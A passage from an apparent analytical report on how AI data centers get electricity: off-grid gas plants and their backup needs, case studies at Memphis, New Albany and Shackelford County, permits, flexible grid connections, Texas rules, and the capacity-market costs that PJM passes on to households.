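Developers have therefore turned to piston engines, which utilities rarely want. Engine makers are expanding faster than big turbine makers. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO expects to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Twenty-two manufacturers now have off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts each, up from 12 a year earlier. This supports SemiAnalysis's view that a shortage of one type of machine doesn't have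 to stop the build-out, although a large engine can take up to ten months to install.

Solar panels with batteries need no fuel or pipeline, but they take up a lot of land. Epoch AI estimates that a data center needs five times its own capacity in solar panels, and that each gigawatt of panels takes up 30 square kilometers. By those figures, a 1 GW data center would need about 150 square kilometers. According to a proposal that Epoch AI cites, a large off-grid solar site takes around two years to build. The sites now operating are much smaller. Crusoe, a data center developer, and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a site in Nevada since June 2025 with 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries. Crusoe reported that the site was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup.

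### Why backup is the hard part

Generators break down and need maintenance. On the grid, customers share the spare plants, and it is unlikely that many plants will fail at the same moment. A company that leaves the grid has to buy its own spares.

Suppose a 500 MW data center runs on 50 MW gas turbines. Ten can carry the load, so the site needs 12 to keep running if any two fail. That is 600 MW of equipment, or 20% extra. With 400 MW turbines, the same site would need two to carry the load and two spares, or 1,600 MW in total. This is one reason small machines suit off-grid sites, even though they burn more gas per unit of electricity.

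Surviving the loss of two turbines is still not enough to match the grid. If each turbine is out of service 5% of the time and they fail independently, the shortfalls are:

| 50 MW turbines | Total capacity | Hours a year with less than 500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 MW | 3,515 |
| 12 | 600 MW | 171 |
| 13 | 650 MW | 27 |
| 14 | 700 MW | 4 |

Pandey and colleagues report that the American grid is available 99.93% of the time on average, which means about six hours a year without power. Matching that would take 14 turbines, including four spares that would cost about $370 million. Pandey and colleagues also describe real designs with similar margins, in which sites that need 200 MW have fleets of 270 to 306 MW.

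A data center's owner can save money by accepting more interruptions. Operators traditionally aimed for 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year, and bought a full set of backup generators to achieve it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's own AI data centers now aim for only 99%, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year, and have no backup generators. They estimate that these generators cost about $1 million per megawatt, so a 500 MW site saves around $500 million without them.

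Training an AI model can tolerate outages because large groups of chips fail often anyway, so the software must already be able to resume. Customers using a finished model notice an outage more, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say AI developers now accept lower reliability for running finished models too. They think this is partly because tenants have nowhere else to go. If so, tenants may ask for better reliability once the power shortage eases.

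In the 12-turbine example, the site would be short by only one turbine's output for nearly 90% of the 171 hours. A data center that could slow a tenth of its work would keep running through most of those hours.

### Three plants

xAI was the first AI developer to do this on a large scale. It built Colossus 1, its first Memphis data center, with 100,000 GPUs, in four months in 2024. The mobile generators that made up for the weak grid connection included 16 MW turbines that arrive by truck and 34 truck-mounted engine systems. Colossus 1 has since connected to the grid, and its generators have moved toward a backup role. It is the clearest example of bridge power working as intended.

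Its successor, Colossus 2, is much larger. The data center is in Memphis, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi state line, and its main power plant is across the line in Southaven. An xAI affiliate bought the plant site in July 2025. A year later, it had 69 temporary turbines and a capacity of about 1,775 MW, comparable to the largest power plants in Mississippi, according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. (SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and now calls its AI business SpaceXAI.) Conventional power plants of that size take more than a year to build.

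The speed depended on a favorable reading of the rules. Mississippi decided that portable turbines could run for up to 12 months without an air permit. The civil rights organization NAACP sued in April 2026, calling the operation an unpermitted power plant. A month earlier, state regulators had approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. In July, SpaceXAI agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027, according to Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*. The permanent plant is smaller than the temporary one, and the campus is still growing. Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, reports that Elon Musk planned to open two more data centers there by the end of 2026. The company has also installed eight turbines made from old jet engines, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI data centres are bringing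 old aircraft engines back to life*.

Meta's plant in New Albany, Ohio, shows what a developer will accept to save time. The energy company Williams is building two 200 MW plants there for Meta. Pandey and colleagues list the equipment at one of them, Socrates South:

- 3 industrial turbines of 23 MW
- 9 industrial turbines of 16.5 MW
- 3 industrial turbines of 14.3 MW
- 15 piston engines of 3.1 MW

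The total is 306 MW. Some of the turbines run steadily, and the engines start quickly if one fails. Mechanics will have to maintain four kinds of machine, which suggests Williams took whatever it could get soonest. The equipment list and a satellite image from 11 November 2025 show the project's progress by then, but they don't establish that the plant is running. SemiAnalysis is also inconsistent about the plant's role. In December 2025 it described Meta's Ohio data centers as mainly supplied by the local utility, but in June 2026 it said the campus would never connect to the PJM grid. The two statements may refer to different buildings.

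OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is a larger test of running off the grid. Its computers will need 1.4 GW, and the power company VoltaGrid is supplying more than 500 piston engines totaling 2.3 GW. Most of the difference is for cooling on the hottest days, and only 10% to 17% is for backup. In October 2025, OpenAI and its partner Oracle ordered a 2.3 GW plant in Texas, apparently this one. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues expected the campus to start "imminently". The maintenance will be heavy. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a fleet of about this size would need almost 40 minor services a week.

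### Orders and running plants

By September 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, about 20 GW of them placed between April and June. *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by the energy data company Cleanview, found plans to build dedicated power supplies for 46 American data centers with a combined capacity of 56 GW. Cleanview identified specific equipment deals at about two-thirds of these data centers, and three-quarters of that equipment was for natural gas.

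Far less on-site power is running than is on order. Holbrook and colleagues put American computing capacity powered on site at about 3 GW, though they say in one place that it is already operating and in another that it will be by the end of 2026. That figure is for computers and the 75 GW on order is presumably for generators, so the two aren't directly comparable. At the Shackelford ratio of 2.3 GW of generators to 1.4 GW of computers, the generators on order could support about 46 GW of computers, roughly 15 times the 3 GW figure.

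A binding order is better evidence than a press release, because the buyer has paid a deposit. But it doesn't guarantee that a power plant will be built. Some buyers order turbines without a data center to use them, and Holbrook and colleagues report that turbines from failed projects are now coming up for resale.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply most new American data centers from 2028, and their title raises the possibility of more than 40 GW of it by that year. Going from 3 GW at the end of 2026 to 40 GW at the end of 2028 would mean multiplying the total by about 3.7 two years in a row. The orders are large enough for that, but it is much less certain that crews can connect so much equipment in time, since SemiAnalysis itself expects the data center industry to be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. The 2028 forecast is best read as developers' goal.

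### Gas pipelines and the conflict involving Iran

A site with its own gas plant depends on a pipeline instead of power lines. Even with a pipeline nearby, the owner needs a firm contract, which reserves a daily quantity of gas, because the pipeline company can cut off customers with cheaper interruptible contracts when supplies are tight. A pipeline failure would also stop every generator at once, including spares. Owners can pay for a second pipeline or on-site fuel storage as protection.

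New pipelines can be late too. Oracle's Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus it is building for OpenAI, was due to receive gas on 15 August 2026, but by then the pipeline had no approved route and no pipe in the ground. The pipeline's builder now aims for February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect April or May. Pipelines are quicker to build in Texas, because a line within the state needs far fewer approvals, and some developers there build their own lines.

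The price of gas has been less of a problem, at least in the United States. The conflict between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026 and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas. The EIA reports that the European benchmark price rose from $11.27 per million Btu in February to $28.51 in October, and that the East Asian price rose by a similar amount. But American gas is on course to average $3.37 for the year, slightly less than in 2025.

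Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) explains that the United States produces more gas than it uses and that its export terminals were already full before the war, so European and Asian buyers couldn't outbid American buyers for more of it. That protection weakens as companies build more terminals. The EIA expects exports to rise from 15.1 billion cubic feet a day in 2025 to 19.0 billion in 2027, although it also expects production to grow faster than demand.

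Forecasts of American gas prices have still moved a lot. In January, EIA's *We expect Henry Hub natural gas spot prices to fall slightly* (2026) forecast a price of just under $4.60 for 2027. By November, the EIA's forecast for the same year was $2.88. The February edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) raised the forecasts for February and March by almost 40% because of a single winter storm.

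Each extra dollar per million Btu in the price of gas adds about $80 million a year to the fuel bill of a plant of small turbines that runs at 1 GW all year. At the European price of October 2026, the plant would spend about $2 billion a year more on fuel than at the American price. An AI company might still pay that, given SemiAnalysis's revenue estimates, but building around the grid with gas is a much better option in Texas than in Germany or Japan.

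### Swings in AI load

Thousands of chips training a model tend to work and pause together, so their demand for electricity jumps up and down. At Colossus 1 it changed by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. A swing of that size barely affects a large grid, but a small group of turbines has to absorb it. Holbrook and colleagues explain that such swings wear out the shafts between turbines and generators by twisting them back and forth. Sudden drops in demand can also push modern gas turbines below about half of their rated output, where they no longer burn cleanly.

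xAI's solution was to install 150 MW of Tesla batteries, which charge and discharge as the load changes. Other suppliers use flywheels, heavy spinning wheels that can store or release energy for 5 to 30 seconds. This equipment is now a routine part of the plans, and it is expensive. Liberty Energy, which builds power plants for data centers, said in July 2026 that its data center clients were buying half as much battery power as gas power on average.

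Batteries have solved this problem for turbines at Memphis, but nobody has yet shown that fuel cells can cope with swings at that scale. Bloom Energy claims that its cells need no extra equipment to do so, but Holbrook and colleagues describe systems that pair them with supercapacitors, which release stored electricity very quickly. They estimate that the 2.45 GW of fuel cells at Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, and the largest existing supercapacitor installation has 58 MW.

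### Permits

Gas generators emit nitrogen oxides. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant in a year usually faces a full federal air quality review, which can add years to a project. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant with good pollution controls would reach that limit at roughly 259 MW. A plant near a gigawatt therefore has to go through the review, use cleaner equipment or find a way to stay under the limit.

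Project Jupiter's developer tried to stay under the 250-ton limit. In November 2025 it applied to build two separate plants, each with its operation capped to keep emissions just below that level. One plant could have emitted 521 tons at full use, and the developer asked to cap it at 248.9. New Mexico's regulator objected that it could not enforce caps so close to the limit, and the developer lowered them to 245. After about 7,155 public comments, it withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. The dispute continued, and the state's Supreme Court paused the permit proceedings in August 2026 and refused in September to let them resume.

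A proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant in Texas, by contrast, got its air permit in less than four weeks for a $900 fee. Developers who have trouble getting permits can choose another state, as xAI did, so permits probably affect where on-site plants are built more than how many are built. The main exception is a project like Jupiter, whose developer has already committed to a site.

### If demand falls

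GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, partly because people expected the internet to use enormous amounts of electricity. Orders then collapsed, and between 2017 and 2022 GE's production fell below 10 GW a year. Pandey and colleagues think this history is why most turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously now.

SemiAnalysis replies that on-site generators remain useful after the grid connection arrives. The owner can keep them as backup, sell their electricity to the grid or move them to another site. Truck-mounted machines are especially easy to move, and buyers in the resale market are currently willing to pay more than the original price.

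This reply works well if one project fails while the others go ahead. If demand for AI computing fell everywhere, many owners would try to sell their generators at the same time, and prices would drop. A hyperscaler would then lose far more on its chips than on its generators, since a power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computers. Companies such as VoltaGrid that own the generators and sell the power face a greater risk, as do their lenders. Lenders already want a long-term contract with a creditworthy customer before they finance a plant, while customers want a credible delivery date before they sign. A developer without several hundred million dollars for deposits can't easily satisfy both, and may have to wait for the grid.

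## The case that flexible and efficient use would free enough power

A developer waiting for a grid connection could ask for one that lets the utility cut the data center's power in the few hours a year when the grid is short of supply. Utilities build enough plants and lines to meet the highest demand they expect, so much of that equipment stands idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), finds that average demand on the largest American grids is only about 53% of the peak. New data centers that cut their draw at the peaks could run on existing plants and connect sooner.

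Long and Lee (2025) make the commercial argument for flexible use in *Bridging the Gap*, written for the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, part of the investment bank. They argue that traditional data centers sold reliability, but AI companies compete on how fast they can deploy large models, so getting power early is worth a few hours of downtime a year. Even the lowest standard grade of data center is rated for 99.671% uptime, which allows about 29 hours of downtime a year.

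In CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, Arushi Sharma Frank proposes that grid operators connect a data center faster, or give it more capacity, in exchange for an enforceable plan to cut its power draw and live data proving that it does so. Sharma Frank also advises Emerald AI, a startup that sells software for making such cuts and ran the best-documented trials of them.

### The 76 GW estimate

Norris and colleagues used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid areas that together serve 95% of the country's peak load. They treated each area's highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most its grid could serve. Then they added a constant new load to every hour and measured how far it would have pushed demand above those peaks.

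Suppose an area's record demand is 100 GW and developers add 10 GW of data centers. The data centers can run at full power whenever other demand is below 90 GW. If other demand reaches 96 GW, they have to cut 6 GW for that hour. Norris and colleagues increased the new load in each area until the cuts averaged 0.25% of the electricity that load could use in a year. At that level, the 22 areas together could take 76 GW of new load.

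A 0.25% cut is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. In the study the cuts are shallower and spread over more hours:

| New load | Share of its electricity cut | Equivalent hours of full shutdown | Hours with any cut | Hours with a cut of over 25% | Hours with a cut of over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 GW | 0.25% | 22 | 85 | 35 | 12 |
| 98 GW | 0.5% | 44 | 177 | 71 | 22 |
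| 126 GW | 1% | 88 | 366 | 142 | 43 |
| 215 GW | 5% | 438 | 1,848 | 721 | 204 |

The hours are averages across the 22 areas. At 76 GW, a typical cut lasts 1.7 hours and averages about a quarter of the new load. But a data center that could cut at most a quarter of its load would cut too little in 35 of the 85 hours, when the grid is under the most strain.

Each additional gigawatt of data centers also requires larger cuts in electricity use than the last. Going from 76 GW to 98 GW more than doubles the total electricity that data centers have to give up. If the additional 22 GW bore all the extra cuts, those data centers would lose the equivalent of about 120 hours of electricity a year.

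The study's biggest omission is the transmission network. A data center could avoid adding to the regional peak and still overload a local line, so Norris and colleagues warn that their results are not an accurate estimate of the load that could be added. They also use peak demand to identify the hours of shortage, which works less well as solar power grows. Some of their assumptions lower the estimate instead. For example, they don't count the reserves that grids keep above their record demand.

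The study finds room for 13 GW in PJM's area at the 0.25% level, although PJM expects to be about 6.6 GW short of accredited capacity in 2027/28. These results are compatible because PJM's forecast already includes many new data centers and assumes they will draw power at the peak. By PJM's formula, 7.2 GW of dependable cuts at the peak would remove the shortage. That would take about 29 GW of data centers cutting their draw by a quarter, or 7.2 GW of data centers that could stop drawing grid power for a few hours.

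The 76 GW is also a one-time gain. SemiAnalysis expects new data centers to add more than that in 2030 alone. Factories and electric heating will compete for the same spare grid capacity. Norris and colleagues present flexibility as a complement to new power plants and lines.

### How a data center cuts its draw

Software can lower the power limit on each chip, which slows the chip. It can also pause a job or run it on fewer chips. A training job first has to save a record of its progress, called a checkpoint, so that it can resume without losing work. Slowing the chips takes almost no preparation, and a modest slowdown often reduces output only slightly, but pausing jobs saves more power.

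Answering users' queries, known as inference, is harder to interrupt. Norris and colleagues cite figures that attribute about 60% of an AI model's annual energy use to inference and 30% to 40% to training. A company can send queries to a data center in another region because the extra travel time is tiny compared with the model's response time. Long and Lee put the network delay between New York and Tokyo at about 170 milliseconds each way, against roughly 20 seconds for a long ChatGPT answer.

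*Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026) describes another option, which is to route queries among different language models at the same site. This can cut the site's power use within seconds and keep it down as long as enough chips are free. When chips run short, queries pile up and the system starts rejecting some.

Batteries and backup generators can replace grid power without slowing the computers. Norris and colleagues count this as flexibility too, because they define flexibility by how much power the site draws from the grid. Operators can also cool a building more at midday, when solar power is plentiful, and less in the evening.

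### What the trials found

In May 2025, Emerald AI tested its software on 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data center in Phoenix. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours on two days, timed to peak demand at two local utilities. The software took 15 minutes to reduce the load and later restored it without a surge.

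The trial included 33 experiments and 212 jobs, and no job slowed down by more than its agreed limit. But those limits were generous. The most flexible jobs could lose up to half their average speed over three to six hours, while those with the strictest limits, such as live inference, could lose none. The researchers chose the limits with industry partners, so the trial doesn't show how many paying customers would accept them. In one of the four test mixes, nearly half the machines were running jobs that the software could not slow down.

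A later trial in London used 96 newer Nvidia chips drawing 130 kilowatts, and the researchers tested the system with 22 simulated grid events over five days. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds of a surprise request, and sustained cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed because the software slowed or postponed the others.

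In a third test, the same team moved 10% of live inference traffic from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak. Moving traffic this way could relieve the overloaded lines around Northern Virginia's data centers, but it might not ease PJM's regional shortage. Chicago's utility, which is also in PJM, took part in the project, so the Illinois chips may well have drawn on the same pool of power plants.

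These results are good evidence that the software works on a small cluster. Emerald AI employees wrote most of both papers, but utilities set the Phoenix targets and chose the London events, which makes the results more credible. The main uncertainty is whether the software would work at a much larger scale, since a 1 GW campus is more than 7,000 times as large as the London cluster. None of these tests came close to a full shutdown, which grid operators sometimes request.

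### Trading flexibility for a faster connection

Data centers have rarely joined programs that pay customers to use less power at peak times. Norris and colleagues explain that the payments were small, while operators faced penalties for interrupting service to their own customers. A data center landlord with many tenants would also have to negotiate who bears the cuts. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, argues that utilities have been offering the wrong reward, because AI companies care little about a discount on electricity but would greatly value connecting to the grid years earlier.

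Google has gone further than most companies in making its power use flexible. It has postponed non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the American Southeast, Europe and Taiwan, according to Norris and colleagues. In August 2025 it announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority that extend the practice to AI work. Google can do this more easily than a data-center landlord because it owns the chips and much of the work that runs on them.

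Texas has the most developed rules. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 law, directs regulators to set connection standards for new sites of 75 MW or more. It also has three provisions on cutting demand:

- Utilities must be able to cut off most large customers connected after 2025 when ERCOT orders emergency blackouts.
- ERCOT can order large sites with enough backup generation to use it or reduce their load, once it has used up nearly all its other options.
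- ERCOT must create a paid service in which large customers agree to cut demand with at least 24 hours' notice.

None of these provisions gives a flexible data center a faster connection. An earlier Texas House version of the bill would have moved flexible sites ahead in the queue if they committed to cuts in power use for at least ten years, but lawmakers left that out of the final law.

Regulators have since restored part of the idea. In June 2026 they approved a new process for studying large requests together. It lets customers connect if they accept power cuts when local lines are overloaded (The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026)). According to LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, an unofficial guide to the rules, a site that takes this option gets guaranteed power up to a set limit and interruptible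 power above it before the new lines are ready. Projects that miss the first batch may have to wait until June 2027 for the next.

The number of requests has slowed grid connections again. ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW of large requests in June, nearly 90% of them from data centers, Utility Dive reported. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request and threatened to deny grid access to developers who did not disclose their owners and finances (Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The queue had reached 474 GW by then, and Abbott also ordered a pause on new data center connections during the audit. In September, regulators adopted connection standards that dropped a proposed non-refundable fee and gave developers longer to start drawing power (DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data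 center interconnection*). Texas now offers flexible data centers a faster route to the grid, but it's too early to tell how much time it saves.

One Texas case shows how strict the terms can be. Under a separate rule for data centers built beside existing power plants, ERCOT has 120 days to study a project and regulators have another 60 to decide (Texas Register (2026)). When Crusoe proposed a data center beside the Goodnight wind farm, regulators required it to disconnect completely, without compensation, if ERCOT ordered it to in a transmission emergency. Crusoe and the site's planned operator objected that taking the whole site offline was disproportionate, Utility Dive reported. The regulators treated the risk as one the companies had accepted in exchange for faster access, according to the law firm White & Case. Software that cuts power by 25% or 40% can't meet that condition. To keep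 computing after such an order, the site needs enough batteries or generators to carry its whole load.

Elsewhere the rules are less settled, as FERC's rejection of most of PJM's plan showed.

### Splitting a training run between sites

Companies could also look for spare power in many places at once. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10 GW training run, far larger than any so far, split between 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of dedicated fiber-optic cable would link them.

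Every site would hold a copy of the model and process its own share of each batch of training data. The sites would then exchange their proposed adjustments to the model, combine them, and start the next batch. Epoch AI estimates that a batch would take about five seconds to process and the exchange less than a quarter of a second. Even if computing stopped during each exchange, a 100-day run would take only about five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings.

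This is a calculation, and nobody has trained a model this way at anything like that scale. Google has split a training run between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because long-distance links add engineering work, permits and points of failure.

Splitting the run across sites helps more where the problem is finding a gigawatt in one place than where a whole region is short of power plants. The plant with the most spare capacity on Epoch AI's list, in Maryland, runs so little because it is used to cover local peaks in demand. A data center that relied on it would still have to cut its draw during those peaks. The other sites would then have to wait for that data center or take over part of its work, and a heat wave could affect many of them on the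 same afternoon.

### Gartner's advice on efficiency, cooling and edge computing

Gartner's recommendations would use less electricity for the same work. Its figure for cooling and other infrastructure in 2026 is 195 TWh, about a third of all data center consumption. That probably includes equipment other than cooling, so the savings from cooling alone would be smaller than these:

| Cut in cooling and other infrastructure | Electricity saved in 2026 | Average power saved | Equivalent growth at the 2026 rate |
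|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 49 TWh | 5.6 GW | 5 months |
| 50% | 98 TWh | 11.1 GW | 10 months |

Halving this overhead worldwide would therefore offset less than a year of growth. Much of the waste is in older corporate data centers, and saving power there doesn't help an AI company that needs a gigawatt in Virginia. Better cooling helps more in hot regions, though, because air conditioning uses the most power on summer afternoons, when many grids are most strained.

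For a single company the gain can be larger. At Gartner's average ratio, a site with a 100 MW connection can run about 65 MW of servers. If it halved its overhead, it could run 79 MW, or 21% more, on the same connection. A company short of power would almost certainly use the savings to run more servers, so its draw from the grid would stay the same. Economists call this a rebound effect. More efficient chips have a similar effect, and by making computing cheaper they can also increase demand for it. Gartner's advice is therefore good for a company that wants to grow within a fixed power supply, but it is unlikely to free much power for anyone else.

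The case for edge computing is weaker. Small sites can use local grid connections that are too small for a large campus, but moving work to them doesn't reduce the electricity it needs, and they often cool their servers less efficiently. The usual reason to put computers near users is to shorten delays, but Long and Lee's comparison suggests that shorter delays matter little for most AI answers. For that work, it is usually easier for a company to use a large data center that already has power, even if it is far away.

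### What idle chips cost

Skeptics reply that an AI company loses more by idling its chips than it saves on electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the servers in a 10 GW cluster cost about $150 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is about $430 for each megawatt-hour the servers consume. The on-site electricity in the earlier piston-engine example cost about $70 per megawatt-hour, so a company that paused its servers just to save on power would give up about six times what it saved.

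This defeats the argument that flexibility saves money on electricity, but advocates mainly offer an earlier start. Opening six months early gains 4,380 hours of computing. At 22 hours of lost computing a year, losing that much would take 200 years. Even at the 5% limit in the Duke study, it would take ten years, which is longer than the chips are likely to last.

The comparison holds only if flexibility gets a data center connected sooner, and the missed delivery dates that SemiAnalysis describes are a reason to doubt that it often will. A flexible data center may need fewer upgrades, but it still needs its own substation. SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to prevail because a company with its own generators can start without waiting for the utility.

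Generators can also make a data center flexible without idling its chips. Backup for all of a 1 GW site costs about $1 billion by SemiAnalysis's figures, or roughly 4% of the $24 billion that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the servers and buildings. The site could then leave the grid in an emergency, as Texas required of Crusoe, and keep computing. This would be much cheaper than running on its own gas plant all year, provided the utility can deliver the connection on time and the site's air permit allows enough hours of generation. The Texas law does not exempt backup generators from emissions limits, even when ERCOT orders a site to use them.

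## The case that the race moves costs onto households and communities

Most data centers share a grid with households and other businesses. Consumer advocates argue that when an AI company secures electricity, these other customers can face higher bills or a less reliable supply. Chilsen of the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, writes in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (2026) that ordinary customers have been paying more "to subsidize Big Tech" for over a year. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, also says that data centers impose costs on other customers.

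Costs can move onto households and communities through the auctions that pay power plants to be available, shared spending on power lines, and plants built for data centers that never arrive. PJM is already short of its reserve target, so a data center that connects without new supply also makes power less reliable for everyone on the grid in an emergency.

### Capacity auctions

PJM's capacity auction pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and customers pay separately for the electricity they use. PJM bases the amount of capacity it seeks on its forecast of peak demand. Plants in the same area generally receive the same price, whether they are new or decades old. Extra demand can therefore raise the payment to every plant, so customers can pay more even if they haven't increased their own use.

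PJM quotes the price in dollars per megawatt per day. In the auction for 2027/28 it bought about 134,500 MW, so each extra $100 in the price costs buyers about $4.9 billion a year:

134,500 MW × $100 × 365 days = $4.9 billion

The prices below come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The data center figures come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, Bowring's firm.

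| Supply year | Price per MW per day | Data centers in PJM's peak forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | no comparable figure |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 21,470 MW |

The price rise from $28.92 to $333.44 adds about $15 billion a year to the cost of the capacity PJM bought for 2027/28. The price has barely moved since 2026/27 because PJM caps it.

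Monitoring Analytics estimates what each auction would have cost without data centers. It attributes to data centers $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges for 2028/29, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges from the last four auctions. For 2027/28 the figure was $6.5 billion, or 40%, Utility Dive reported. Data centers made up only about 10% of the forecast peak that year. Their share of the cost is much larger because, in a tight market, the last few thousand megawatts of demand sharply raise the price for all the rest.

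Chilsen writes that data centers "cost consumers" the full $29.4 billion, which overstates what other customers have paid. PJM won't start collecting the charges from the last two auctions until June 2027 and June 2028, and data centers will pay part of the total. If customers share the 2027/28 charges in proportion to their peak demand, data centers will pay about $1.7 billion of the $16.4 billion and everyone else will pay $14.7 billion, compared with $9.9 billion without data centers. The extra $4.8 billion comes to about $72 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, although businesses would pay much of it.

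### Shared power lines

A data center usually pays for the equipment that serves only its site. Upgrades deeper in the network, such as a new high-voltage line, serve many customers, and utilities often spread the cost among them. Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order to PJM did not address who pays for these upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

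Transmission has contributed little to the recent increase in PJM's costs. Monitoring Analytics found that transmission costs per megawatt-hour rose 5.6% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while capacity costs tripled. But customers pay for a power line over decades, so most of the cost of lines now under construction is not yet on their bills.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the Texas grid to estimate the effect of 371 announced projects totaling 38.9 GW by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or $164 a year for a home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and transmission charges 32%. Texas has no capacity auction, so the wholesale increase there is in the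 price of electricity itself.

The rules made a large difference. Allowing new gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents. Leaving data centers out of the group that shares transmission costs raised it to 1.87 cents. These figures assume the announced projects get built, which is unlikely given how many speculative requests Texas has received.

### Paying for data centers that never arrive

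PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, when nobody knows how many of the planned data centers will open. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the costs in the 2027/28 auction to data centers, and about $6.2 billion of that was for ones that did not yet exist, according to Utility Dive. If those projects fail, other customers will pay nearly all of that money for capacity nobody needed.

The commitment lasts longer where a regulated utility builds a plant itself and recovers the cost from its customers. Suppose it spends $2 billion on a plant for a data center and recovers the money evenly over 30 years. If the data center closes after ten years, about $1.3 billion remains to be paid, before interest. Unless the utility finds another large customer, it will ask regulators to let it charge its other customers for the remainder.

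In November 2026, state consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its December capacity auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* that they warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs. PJM had proposed something similar in its August plan for large customers, which FERC mostly rejected in October. Chilsen explains that PJM would have stopped buying capacity for new customers of at least 50 MW that brought none of their own, because from June 2027 it could have cut their power in emergencies instead.

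### How much of the increase data centers explain

Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics calculates that data centers added $11.11 to the 2026 price through the capacity market. That is 9.7% of the price and at most 29% of the increase from a year earlier.

Most of the increase came from the price of electricity itself, which rose by $23.47. Much of that rise came from January 2026, when power cost $191 per megawatt-hour, probably because of severe winter weather and expensive gas. From March to June, it cost $85 to $92. Bowring told Utility Dive that data centers have also raised energy and transmission costs. The $11.11 estimate excludes those effects, so it covers only part of the data centers' impact.

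PJM responded to the monitor's criticism by saying that its prices accurately reflect supply and demand, according to Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid*. SemiAnalysis instead blames PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimate that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Outsiders would need SemiAnalysis's paid model to check that estimate.

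This $12 billion can't simply be subtracted from the monitor's $29.4 billion. The monitor removes the data centers under PJM's rules, while SemiAnalysis includes them but corrects what it considers errors in those rules. A badly designed auction would make any increase in demand more expensive, so both estimates can count the same dollars.

National studies have found much smaller effects, or even savings. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research organization, studied retail prices from 2015 to 2024 in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026). It estimates that doubling data center capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5%. The American Public Power Association reports that EPRI used a statistical method to control for data centers choosing places where power is already cheap, which could otherwise hide an increase they cause.

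The savings probably arise because much of a utility's spending is fixed. If a grid has spare plants and lines, a new customer helps pay for them and everyone's share falls. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group found the same pattern, with real prices falling by more than one cent per kilowatt-hour over five years in the states where demand grew fastest. They found that commercial customers gained most, whereas EPRI found that households did.

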